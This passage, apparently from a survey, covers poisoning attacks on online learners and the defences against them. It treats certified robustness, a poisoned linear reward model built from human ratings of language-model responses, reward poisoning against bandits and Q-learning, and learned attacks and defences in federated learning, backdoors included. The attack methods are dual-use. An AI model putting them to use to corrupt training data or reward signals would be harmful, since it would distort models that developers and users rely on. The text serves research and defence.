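### Tests on images and human feedback

Bose and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet18 network, already trained on another image collection, to turn each image into a list of features. They then reduced the features to 30 dimensions and trained the linear classifier on them. The attacker supplied between 1 and 5 per cent of the points.

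They chose the settings from a grid of five learning rates, from 0.00005 to 0.005, and five penalties, from 0.003 to 0.06. To imitate a designer who has not seen the real data, they calculated the clean losses and certificates on other pairs of classes. For separating the digits 1 and 7, for example, they used 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 3 and 8, and 0 and 6.

They then tried three attacks against the chosen learner. One took a single large gradient step from a random point to raise the adversarial loss, another took several small steps, and the third reversed the label of an arbitrary data point. The first two attackers could read the model at every update. Even the strongest attack at each value of ε caused less loss than the certificate allowed. A valid certificate requires this, but the result doesn't show how tight the certificate is. The paper presents the gaps only as graphs, without stating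 their size.

A gap like this can arise because the certificate is loose, the attacks are weak, or both. In the running-average example, the gap between the constant push and the certificate is 0.029, and an attacker who reacts to the model closes more than half of it. In the gradient attacks on the classifiers, the attacker also reacts to the model but, as described, does not plan beyond the next update, so a better attack could come closer to the certificate.

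The final experiment used HelpSteer, an open dataset of human ratings of language-model responses. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response and then guides the training of a language model. Anyone who can submit ratings can try to distort the reward model, for instance so that it favours a political group or unscientific claims.

The reward model in this test was again linear. BERT, an older language model, converted each prompt and response into features, which Bose and colleagues also reduced to 30 dimensions. They rescaled the ratings, which ran from 0 to 4, to lie between −1 and 1, multiplied the features by the rescaled ratings, and trained with the hinge loss. A middle rating of 2 becomes 0, so an example with that rating only shrinks the parameters. The learner therefore resembles a classifier of good and bad responses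 more than a model that predicts the rating.

For both helpfulness and correctness, learners with settings chosen using the certificates had lower certified losses and were less vulnerable to the attacks than a comparison learner. This is a fairly weak comparison, however, because the published version describes the comparison learner's settings as arbitrarily chosen. A better test would use a comparison learner with settings chosen only for performance on clean data, as a designer who ignored poisoning would choose them.

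The certificates also apply to a long-run average that these learners may be slow to reach. The penalty makes the influence of old parameters fade over about 1/(ρη) updates, which ranges from 3,300 to 6.7 million across the grid. Training on the data can correct some errors much sooner, but in a short run the starting term h(θ₀)/T may matter as much as the certificate.

### Certificates for fixed datasets and other recent bounds

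Most earlier certificates assume that the attacker poisons a dataset before training begins. Bose and colleagues include the 2017 certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues for linear models in this group. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only labels and wants a linear classifier to misclassify one chosen input. They prove that even for a fixed dataset, calculating how much poisoning it can withstand is NP-complete, so they calculate lower and upper bounds instead.

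*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies models trained by gradient descent without changing the model or the training algorithm. It uses convex relaxations to enclose all the parameters that training could reach under the permitted poisoning. The guarantees cover attacks on overall accuracy, attacks on particular predictions, and backdoors. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to privacy and to the removal of data from trained models. It assumes an attacker who knows the data, the initial model and all the training settings.

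Bose and colleagues classify the certificates of Sosnin and colleagues as covering attackers who do not adapt. In principle, enclosing all reachable parameters could also cover adaptive attackers, if the calculation allows for new poisoned points to be chosen at every update. The drawback is that it must then assume the worst outcome at every step, whereas a bound on the long-run average can account for poisoned points arriving only a fraction ε of the time.

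Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), measure an attack by time instead of by the number of poisoned points. They define robustness against attacks that began no more than a certain time ago, or lasted no longer than a certain time. They argue that an attacker may easily send more points but cannot send them in the past. This idea might also apply to an online learner such as the running average. If an attacker took over the whole stream five updates ago and η = 0.1, the model has moved at most 41 per cent of the way from its earlier value to any point the attacker could send. However, Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons a stored dataset all at once and does not react to training.

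Some newer bounds apply to training that proceeds in rounds. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) studies a method of adjusting language models with user preferences, in which an attacker can manipulate up to m preferences in each round. The probability that the attack changes the final model is at most

(2m + 1)b/√(2πs)

where s is the number of users and b the number of rounds. With a million users, ten rounds and five manipulated preferences in each, this is 4.4 per cent. The guarantee allows the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. If the preferences affect the model only by deciding each round's outcome, adapting should help very little. Until the attacker changes one outcome, training proceeds exactly as it would without an attack, so even an adaptive attacker needs a round that was nearly tied.

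*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* analyses a defence that makes the data features less sensitive to the attacker along selected dimensions. In a special case where these dimensions stay the same over time, their term in the bound on the learner's excess error has a factor of 1/T, where T is the number of tasks. In the running-average example, by contrast, an attacker who always proposes 3 keeps the long-run squared error above 0.0225, however small the learning rate.

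Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Their general bound applies to any update rule, but using it requires finding a useful h and proving its C for every possible model, which is much harder when θ has millions of dimensions and the update is not linear. They suggest using AI systems to search for h, since researchers have trained such systems to find Lyapunov functions. A poor guess for h would still give a valid bound, provided that C is calculated rigorously.

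## Bandits and reinforcement learners, which choose their own data

In most of the models so far, clean data keep arriving whatever the learner does, and they reduce the error caused by poisoning. But some learners choose what they observe. A multi-armed bandit repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. A news site that learns which article to show gets no clicks on the articles it leaves out. If an attacker makes a good article look bad, the site stops showing it and no longer collects the data that would correct the mistake.

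A reinforcement learner's actions also influence the next state of its environment. The attacker's state must therefore include both the environment's state and the learner's estimates. The attacker usually acts by changing the reward, which in many systems comes from users' clicks, purchases or ratings. Numerical examples below without a cited source are new calculations.

### Forcing a bandit to pull one arm

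*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who wants the learner to pull an inferior target arm in almost every round. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the true reward, then lowers the reward by some amount before the learner receives it. The size of the attack is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target arm's. Each time the learner pulls a better arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by slightly more than Δᵢ, so the target looks like the best arm. A good bandit algorithm pulls inferior arms only about log T times in T rounds, so the attacker alters only about log T rewards. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

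A real attacker doesn't know the means and has to use averages. The simplest learner to attack is ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the highest average so far and occasionally explores by picking an arm at random. (This ε is unrelated to the attacker's share of the data.) Let Nᵢ be the number of times the learner has pulled arm i, and N† the number for the target. With high probability, the average of N true rewards lies within W(N) of the mean, where W(N) shrinks roughly as 1/√N. After every pull of another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough that

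average reward of arm i, as the learner sees it ≤ average reward of the target − 2W(N†)

The target's average can later fall by at most 2W(N†) through bad luck, so it stays the highest. The learner therefore pulls other arms only when it explores. The attacker's total payment on arm i after an alteration follows from the same condition:

total paid on arm i = Nᵢ × (true average of arm i − average of the target + 2W(N†))

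Replacing the averages with means adds at most W(Nᵢ) + W(N†) to the bracket, so the total is less than Nᵢ(Δᵢ + W(Nᵢ) + 3W(N†)). If the learner explores in round t with probability proportional to 1/t, then Nᵢ and the cost both grow as log T.

With two arms and an exploration probability of 1/t, the learner should pull the non-target arm about 5 times in 10,000 rounds. In Jun and colleagues' simulation, it pulled that arm 6 times and the target 9,994 times. Extending the attack to 10¹⁰ rounds would raise the expected number of non-target pulls only to about 12.

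Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms explore without randomness. They add a bonus to each arm's average, for example 3σ√(ln t/Nᵢ), where σ measures the noise in the rewards, and pull the arm with the highest sum. Suppose the attacker keeps arm i's average at least m below the target's. The learner returns to arm i only when its bonus exceeds m, which requires

Nᵢ ≤ 9σ² ln t / m²

so the number of pulls is again logarithmic. A larger m means fewer but larger alterations. If the attacker knows T in advance, an m proportional to σ√(ln T) makes the total grow only as √(ln T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), which proves the first lower bound on the cost of such attacks, also achieves this rate and shows that it is close to the best possible.

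These attackers make the smallest change that keeps the target ranked first, without planning ahead. The learner then chooses the target because it selects actions with high rewards.

Some of the individual changes behind these totals are large, however. For a UCB learner with σ = 0.1, m = 0.1, a gap of 1 and a 95 per cent confidence level, the first alteration lowers a reward of about 1 to about −2.4, because a single change must correct the average of two pulls and allow for noise in the target's only reward. An attacker can't make such a change to a click, which is either 0 or 1. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a new analysis.

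Protecting the reward signal would not stop every attack either. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker changes which arm the system pulls and leaves the reward alone, so the learner credits one arm with another's reward. Against UCB, the number of changed pulls also grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the attacker needn't know the arms' mean rewards.

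### Poisoning a table of values

A reinforcement learner must learn the long-run value of a move as well as its immediate reward. In Q-learning, the learner stores a table with an estimate Q(x, b) for every environment state x and every move b. The estimate is the total discounted reward it expects if it makes that move and then plays as well as it can. After moving from x to x′ and receiving a reward r that the attacker has changed by u, it updates one entry:

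Q′(x, b) = (1 − η)Q(x, b) + η( r + u + γ × the largest Q(x′, b′) over all moves b′ )

Here γ is the learner's discount factor. An error in one entry spreads to the states that lead to it, because each update uses the next state's value, discounted by γ.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) write the attack as a decision process with state (x, b, x′, r, Q). The action u must lie between −M and M. The attacker's target policy prescribes moves in some or all environment states. The attacker incurs a cost of 1 at each step unless the learner's table Q ranks a prescribed move first in every one of those states. This cost measures how long the learner goes without adopting the target policy, whereas the bandit attacker's cost measures how much the rewards change.

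The limit M determines whether an attack can work. Changing every reward by M changes every value by M + γM + γ²M + …, or M/(1 − γ). No attack can change the values by more than this, so every entry of the table eventually lies within M/(1 − γ) of its correct value Q*. To reverse the order of two moves, the attacker can raise the value of the worse move and lower the value of the better one, but this cannot succeed if their correct values differ by more than 2M/(1 − γ).

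Zhang and colleagues prove that large enough changes work by constructing a false table. It raises the values of the prescribed moves by M/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the other moves in the same states by the same amount. They then calculate the rewards that would produce this table. No reward has to change by more than M, because the entry itself contributes at most M/(1 + γ) and the next state at most γM/(1 + γ). The false table makes the prescribed moves best if 2M/(1 + γ) exceeds the largest gap that the attacker must close.

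They illustrate the resulting thresholds with a chain of five states. The learner receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state.

| Limit on each change | Threshold in the chain | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between best and second-best move | 0.0069 | The learner eventually finds the correct policy |
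| Below (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap the attacker must close | 0.0069 | The attacker cannot maintain the target policy |
| Above (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap the attacker must close | 0.132 | A fixed attack succeeds |
| Large enough for the fast adaptive attack below | 1, found by simulation | That attack succeeds quickly |

With γ = 0.9, the third threshold is 19 times the second, and the theory leaves open what happens between them. In the experiments, attacks with M = 0.1 still succeeded, so meeting the third threshold is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed. The first threshold also suggests defending the learner by designing rewards so that the best move is better than the others by a wide margin.

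### Why watching the learner makes the attack faster

A fixed attack changes each reward according to the environment's state and the learner's move, without using the learner's Q-table. It can succeed only after the learner has tried the relevant moves, and the learner may rarely reach the states where those moves matter. Suppose a learner has two possible moves and picks one at random on a tenth of its steps, otherwise taking the one it rates higher. It makes the lower-rated move with probability 0.05, and makes such a move four times in a row with probability 1 in 160,000. In the worst case, the time needed to try every move in every state grows exponentially with the number of states.

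An attacker who reads the table can lead the learner to those states. The fast adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues begins with the target state furthest from the starting state. It changes the rewards along the way so that the learner prefers moves towards the target state, then changes the rewards there so that the prescribed move ranks first. It next targets the second-furthest state, without undoing what the learner was taught in the first. At every step, it makes the smallest change to the reward that puts the moves in the desired order after the learner updates its table.

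When the attacker cares about only a few states, the cost of this attack is at most polynomial in the total number of states. But the bound rises quickly with the number of target states. With two moves and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the bound's main term by 20.

In the chain, the learner was off the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps under the fixed attack, and 30.4 under the fast adaptive attack. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the fixed attack had a limit of M = 0.2 and the adaptive one M = 1. A fairer test gave both the same limit. At M = 1, the best adaptive attack took 13 steps, while the best fixed attack improved only slightly as M rose. At M = 0.1, adapting did not help. With M = 2 and chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps off the target policy grew roughly exponentially with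 chain length under fixed attacks and linearly under adaptive ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, using TD3, a refinement of the DDPG method described earlier. They replaced the all-or-nothing cost with a measure of how far the table was from the target. An attacker trained from scratch never enforced every prescribed move in any of the four test problems, probably because its exploration seldom reached the rarer target states. Training worked better when it started from the hand-designed fast adaptive attack. On a grid of 100 states, this cut the time needed to enforce the harder target policy from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

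### When the attacker does not know the environment

These attacks require knowledge of the environment's rewards and transitions, which is unrealistic for a large system. The attacker in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* learns only by watching the learner. The learner is a neural network that repeatedly plays with its current policy, then updates the policy on that experience. Before each update, the attacker may alter the recorded states, actions or rewards, but only in a limited number of rounds and by a limited amount in each.

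To predict the effect of an alteration, the attacker keeps a copy of the learner. If it can read the learner's parameters, it copies them. Otherwise, it trains the copy with the same algorithm on the same data, including the poisoned data. It calculates the next policy with and without the best alteration it can find, and attacks only if the difference is large compared with earlier rounds. This rule is much like the one described earlier for rationing bandit attacks.

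An attacker who steers the learner away from a high immediate reward may put it on a path to a higher one later. To avoid this, the attacker trains a second network, called an adversarial critic, to estimate the long-run value of the learner's moves. The attacker can estimate this well because it sees the true rewards, while the learner sees the altered ones. The attacker is still greedy with respect to the learner's future, since it does not plan for how the learner itself will change.

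The tests covered four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks. Attacking at moments chosen this way usually reduced the learner's rewards more than attacking at random moments. Random alterations were often harmless and sometimes helped the learner. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew the learner's algorithm but not its parameters. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. Its attacker changes both the reward and the next state in the learner's data, using information about the environment that it gathers before or during the attack.

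### Which environments can an attacker exploit cheaply?

The thresholds for Q-learning limit each change but not the total. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask whether the attacker can enforce a target policy while keeping the total change sublinear in the number of episodes T, so that the average change per episode becomes negligible as T grows. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d features of the state and move. These features link the rewards of different moves, so the attacker can't always make one move look bad without affecting another.

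Their test is a convex optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false rewards, linear in the same features, that maximise a margin m subject to three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target move is worth at least m more than any other.
2. The rewards for target moves stay the same.
3. The coefficients of the false rewards at each stage form a vector no longer than √d.

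An attacker can enforce the target policy at sublinear cost if and only if the largest possible m is positive. The second condition is the idea behind lowering the rewards of other arms in a bandit, since the attack then has no cost while the learner follows the target policy. If that policy looks strictly best, a no-regret learner, whose average regret goes to zero, soon follows it almost always, so the total cost grows more slowly than T.

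A choice between three equally spaced doses of a drug shows how an attack can fail. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the dose, and the attacker wants the learner to prefer the middle one. The middle dose then has a reward equal to the average of the other two, so it can't beat both. The best the attacker can do is make all three look equal, which gives m = 0. The learner then has no reason to stop trying the other two, and the attacker has to keep corrupting the rewards. If each dose had its own feature, this protection would disappear, because the attacker could lower the rewards of the other two independently.

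The "if and only if" result does not prove that every learner is safe in an environment classed as unattackable. An environment counts as attackable if an attack that needs little tampering exists against every no-regret learner. To show that an environment is not attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore need only one learner that resists, and they use a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB.

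They also connect the test to the earlier thresholds by giving the largest margin as 2(M − M₃)/(1 + γ), where M is the limit on each reward change and M₃ is the third threshold in the table above. This formula assumes that every state and move has its own feature. For the five-state chain with M = 0.1, the margin is about −0.03, yet attacks with that limit succeeded in the 2020 experiments. In this case, the formula is therefore better read as a sufficient condition for attack than as an exact boundary.

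An attacker who must learn the environment can spend the first √T episodes steering the learner and collecting data, then switch to a fixed penalty on unwanted moves. The total attack cost grows at most as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. This result assumes a particular kind of optimistic, model-building learner, enough exploration, a known set of states that the learner never leaves, and success in the first stage. A failed test in this setting does not show that the environment is safe.

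The experiments used three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run, and balancing a pendulum. None is exactly linear, so the researchers trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Different training runs produced different features, and the test could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers collected 100 cases of each classification and attacked for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the target policy in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable cases, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones. The test therefore predicts the outcome well for a given set of features, but it cannot show that the underlying task is safe.

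### Exploiting a learning defender through play

An attacker may not need to alter any data if the learner observes its ordinary behaviour. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025), a defender uses Q-learning to decide which of three connected computer assets to protect, and treats the attacker as part of the environment. The attacker knows the game and the learning rule and sees every move, so it can calculate the defender's Q-table and the probability of each defence.

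The attacker's state consists of the network's condition and the 36 entries of that table. The attacker may do best by choosing a poor attack now if it teaches the defender to protect the wrong asset later. Arslantas and colleagues approximate the value of each state with a neural network and improve the estimate by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. In this game, the resulting attacker earned more than one that also knew the Q-table but maximised only the immediate reward.

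Making the defender choose more randomly reduced the planning attacker's advantage over an attacker that used ordinary Q-learning. But it also increased the planning attacker's total reward, so a defender can do worse overall even when planning helps the attacker less.

The theory gives little assurance that the computed attack is close to optimal. It bounds the error of an approximation based on sampled Q-tables. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95 and a moderate amount of randomness, the bound is informative only if every possible table lies within about two millionths of a sampled one, and no computer could sample the 36-dimensional space of tables that densely.

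### Learners that tolerate corrupted rewards

Attacks that need little corruption work on bandits because standard algorithms decide early which arms to drop. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an attacker who corrupts roughly the first log T rounds can make a learner discard the best arm permanently. They look for learners whose regret rises gradually with the total corruption B, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

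If B is known, the learner can widen its confidence intervals. Corruption of size B can move an average of N rewards by at most B/N, so the learner adds B/N to the usual allowance for noise and discards an arm only when its average is below the highest average by more than twice the total. For B = 50, the extra allowance is 0.5 after 100 pulls and 0.01 after 5,000.

To handle an unknown B, Lykouris and colleagues run several versions of the learner in parallel. The slower versions make fewer of the choices, so on average they receive little of the corruption, and they can override the faster ones. Regret grows linearly with B. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves the guarantee, also without requiring the amount of corruption to be known in advance.

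This is compatible with the attacks that succeed with only logarithmic total corruption, because the two kinds of attacker have different information. In the corruption model, the attacker must decide on its changes before it knows which arm the learner will draw, so random choices help the learner. To keep a good arm looking bad, this attacker has to corrupt it in every round, which makes the total corruption proportional to T. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' model sees the choice first and needs to change the reward only when the learner pulls that arm, so choosing randomly doesn't help.

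Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) compare the two cases in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. In the table, K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the best arm and each of the others. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

| When the attacker acts | Does the learner know B? | Regret at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | Yes | K log T/Δ + B |
| Before the pull | No | K log² T/Δ + B |
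| After the pull | Yes | K log T/Δ + KB |
| After the pull | No | √(KT) + KB² |

The extra factor of K in the third row is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and the attacker replaces each 1 with a 0. During the first KB rounds the learner sees only zeros, so it cannot tell the arms apart, and it pulls at least one of them no more than B times. If that is the good arm, the attack stays within its budget and the learner loses almost KB in reward.

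The last row gives up the logarithmic regret that good bandit algorithms achieve on clean data, because a learner with logarithmic regret is always vulnerable to a logarithmic budget if the attacker can react to its choices. Such an attacker can force regret proportional to T with a budget of the same order as the learner's regret without an attack. With T = 1,000,000 and ten arms, the guarantee in the last row is of little use once B reaches about 300, whereas an attacker who must commit before seeing the learner's choices needs a budget of order T to do as much damage. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds a similar limit, of order √T, for bandits whose rewards are linear in known features.

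A learner that knows B still faces this trade-off. With the wider intervals, it needs at least 2B/Δ pulls to discard an inferior arm even if nobody attacks. Each pull loses Δ, so it loses at least 2B on every such arm, and an attacker needs a correspondingly larger budget to cause more damage.

In return, the learner gets a guarantee on its regret, which Wang and colleagues measure on the true rewards, not the altered ones, so low regret means that the learner chose well. The guarantee limits the total loss over T rounds but does not stop an attacker from influencing particular choices.

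The right model for a real system depends on what the attacker can see and alter. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of bots that search until an advertisement appears and then don't click on it. Such a bot resembles the stronger attacker in that it sees the advertisement before responding, but it can't change honest users' clicks. If advertisement A has a true click rate of 10 per cent and B has one of 8 per cent, bots that never click on A must make up more than 20 per cent of views to put B ahead. If they also click on B every time, 2 per cent is enough.

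## Defence as a game between learner and attacker

Suppose the running average is at 2 with η = 0.1, and its operator discovers that an attacker has been sending the value 12. The operator adds a filter that rejects any point more than 9 away from the model. This filter fully blocks a replay of the old attack. But an attacker who knows about it can send 11, which moves the model by 0.9 instead of 1.0, so the filter removes only a tenth of the damage.

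A filter is part of the update rule f, so adding one changes the attacker's decision process and best policy. The defender should therefore judge each rule by the best attack against it. Research on corruption-robust bandits does this by proof, while tuning by certificate substitutes an upper bound for the best attack. Game theory also covers defenders who must calculate or simulate the attacker's response.

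### Who moves first

Let U(f, φ) be the learner's expected loss when it uses the rule f and the attacker follows the policy φ. In a Stackelberg game, the learner commits to f, and the attacker then chooses φ⋆(f), the policy that best serves its own aims against f. The learner's problem is to

choose f to minimise U(f, φ⋆(f))

Like offline poisoning, this is a bilevel problem, but the learner now solves the outer problem and the attacker solves the inner one. This formulation suits a defence that is hard to change and that the attacker can discover, for instance because the software is public.

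In a simultaneous-move game, neither side knows the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. It often requires random choices, so it suits a defender who can keep the current settings secret.

In a stochastic game, both sides act at every step, and their actions together determine the next state. If the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses, the value W of a state satisfies

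W(s) = the minimum over p of the maximum over a of E[ loss(s, b, a) + γ W(s′) ]

where p is a set of probabilities from which the learner draws its action b. If the learner has only one possible action, this reduces to the attacker's Bellman equation. A stochastic game suits a learner that can change its defence between updates. It can also have a leader: in a Stackelberg Markov game, the learner commits to a policy for choosing defences instead of a single defence.

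### Choosing a clipping radius

Clipping limits the influence of distant points without rejecting them. The running average becomes

θ′ = θ + η clip(a − θ)

where clip leaves differences of up to c unchanged and shortens larger ones to c. No point can then move the model by more than ηc.

In the following new calculation, η is 0.1, the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the points, and the clean points are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean either stays fixed or rises by 0.05 per update. The attacker wants the model as far below the mean as possible, so its best point is always at least c below the model. A lower model now also means a lower model later, so planning ahead adds nothing. If we ignore the model's random fluctuations, it settles at the distance L below the mean for which

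η [ (1 − ε) m(L) − εc ] = rise in the mean per update

where m(L) is the average clipped difference between a clean point and the model.

| Radius c | Fixed mean, with attacker | Rising mean, no attacker | Rising mean, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

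If the mean never moved, the smallest radius would be best. When the mean is rising, a small radius prevents the learner from keeping up, while a large one gives the attacker more influence. The best radius is about 2.25, but only for this rate of change and this attacker's share.

Keeping the radius secret would not help here, because a point a thousand units below the model is the best attack against every radius in the table. The Stackelberg and simultaneous versions of the game therefore have the same solution. Secrecy could help a filter that rejects distant points, because an attacker who overestimates the radius will have the point rejected.

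A learner could also widen the radius when the data seem to be changing and narrow it afterwards. The attacker would then have a reason to imitate a change, and the learner would face a stochastic game instead of a single choice of c.

### A learned attack on federated learning

Researchers have developed these games furthest in federated learning. In each round, the selected devices, called clients, use their private data to calculate updates to the server's global model θ. The server combines these updates using an aggregation rule, which is part of f. A plain average gives no protection, since one update a hundred times the normal size outweighs nine honest ones.

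Robust rules limit this influence in different ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and norm clipping shortens long updates. FLTrust compares each update with one the server calculates from a small trusted dataset. None of them works best in every setting. In a test with 5 malicious clients out of 20, *FedStrategist* (2025) found that Krum failed completely when honest clients had very different data.

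Most attacks on these rules optimise a single round. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) instead models the attack as a decision process. As in the earlier backdoor attack, the state is the global model and the selected malicious clients. The reward for each step is the increase in the model's loss. These increases add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so the attacker cares only about the final model.

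A policy that took a whole neural network as input and produced a whole update would be too expensive to train. Li, Sun and Zheng therefore give the policy only the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients selected. The action shrinks to three numbers, which control a local search for a harmful update:

1. how many steps the search takes in directions that raise the loss,
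2. how much weight it puts on staying close to the direction of honest updates,
3. how large the resulting update is.

The attacker also needs a simulator, because it cannot see the honest clients' data. During the first 100 rounds, it behaves honestly and watches how the global model changes. It then searches for images whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed change, and removes noise from them with a second network. Simulated honest clients draw their data from these images and the attacker's own. The attacker trains its policy against this simulated system using TD3 reinforcement learning, and keeps improving it until round 400 of 1,000.

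In the main tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server selected 10 clients per round. On MNIST, the learned attack reduced accuracy under Krum to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Under a median with norm clipping, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent on average. The competing attacks did less damage even though they could read the honest clients' updates. The learned attack still worked with 8 malicious clients, but with 7 no attack did much harm.

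Planning helped the attacker most after rounds in which the server happened to select many malicious clients. Around round 200 it selected five, and accuracy dropped under every attack. Accuracy recovered quickly under the single-round attacks but stayed low under the learned one. With these numbers, malicious clients make up at least half of the selection in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. A rule that is safe against the average malicious share of 20 per cent therefore also has to withstand rounds without an honest majority.

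Li, Sun and Zheng also bound what the attacker loses by training on the wrong data. They measure the error by how far the estimated data would have to move to match the real data, so a slightly blurred image counts as a small error. The L1 distance in the earlier bound would count it as completely wrong. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, plain averaging and every client taking part in every round, but none of these holds in the main experiments.

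An attacker that re-plans does not always need to know the aggregation rule. The attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses the new global model to estimate whether the server used the malicious update, then adjusts its camouflage accordingly.

### Training a defence against many attackers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, treat the server as the leader in a Stackelberg Markov game. Two of them had worked on the learned attack. The server doesn't know which type of attacker it faces, where a type includes the attacker's aim, method and settings. It starts with a probability for each type k. If ψ is the server's policy and J its expected total reward, the standard solution is to

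choose ψ to maximise the average over k of J(ψ, φₖ⋆(ψ), k)

where φₖ⋆(ψ) is the best response of an attacker of type k. This produces one compromise policy that stays the same however much the attacker reveals during training. Li and colleagues therefore replace ψ in this formula with the policy that results from adjusting ψ to experience in the real system. The server is then looking for a good starting point, not a finished defence. They call the solution a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium.

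The server's action also consists of three numbers: a clipping threshold for updates, the share of extreme values to trim from each parameter, and the strength of a final clean-up of the trained network. The clean-up either limits the signals inside the network or removes suspicious parts of it. The clipping threshold involves the same trade-off as the radius c. In one test against a backdoor spread over several clients, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100 to 44 per cent, but also cut ordinary accuracy from 63 to 36 per cent.

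The server first trains the defence policy in a simulated system with 10 clients instead of the real 100. It holds 100 to 200 genuine images and uses generative models to produce the rest. In each of 100 iterations, it samples ten attacks, improves any attackers that can learn so that they do better against the current defence, and then improves the defence. Once real training begins, the server keeps adjusting the defence policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10.

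The table gives average results over 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy on ordinary images followed by the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust with clean-up | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| Untargeted | 14 / 3 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70 / 78 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| Untargeted and single backdoor | 31 / 82 | 68 / 3 | 69 / 0 |
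| Untargeted and distributed backdoor | 11 / 18 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

The learned defence does well against mixed attacks, where hand-tuned rules often interfere with each other when combined. But this version was trained on the same kinds of attack, and none of them adapts. The table therefore shows that the server can cope without knowing which of these attacks it faces, but it doesn't show whether the server can withstand an attacker that re-plans.

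A second version of the defence was trained against learned attackers, including the one from *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*. On MNIST it kept average accuracy at 87 per cent under the learned untargeted attack, compared with 90 per cent for plain averaging with no attack. The learned backdoor attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time against this version and 99 per cent of the time against Krum. The version trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly to the learned untargeted attack on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that a defence needs to train against adaptive opponents.

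Even here, the defender adapts last. The learned attackers finish training before the first round, against the server's starting policy. The server then adjusts its policy, but the attackers do not retrain in response, as they would under the definition of the equilibrium. An attacker that kept learning during the real training would be a harder test.

### Computation, simulation and unknown aims

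Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but only to a first-order equilibrium, at which neither side can gain much from a small change of policy. A completely different attack might still do better. Halving the permitted error takes 4 times as many iterations and 16 times as many samples per iteration, so 64 times as many samples in total.

The proof also assumes that the attacker gains whenever the defender loses. This is true of an attacker who only wants to ruin the model, but an attacker hiding a backdoor shares the defender's interest in accuracy on ordinary inputs.

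A defence policy trained only in simulation can perform poorly on the real system. Under one untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, a policy taken straight from the simulator gave an average accuracy of 13 per cent, while one that started at random and adapted to the real system gave 38 per cent. Training in the simulator and then adapting to the real system gave 69 per cent. The simulator also depends on the server's genuine images. On MNIST, reducing them from 100 to 20 left two digits without examples and lowered accuracy from 90 to 69 per cent.

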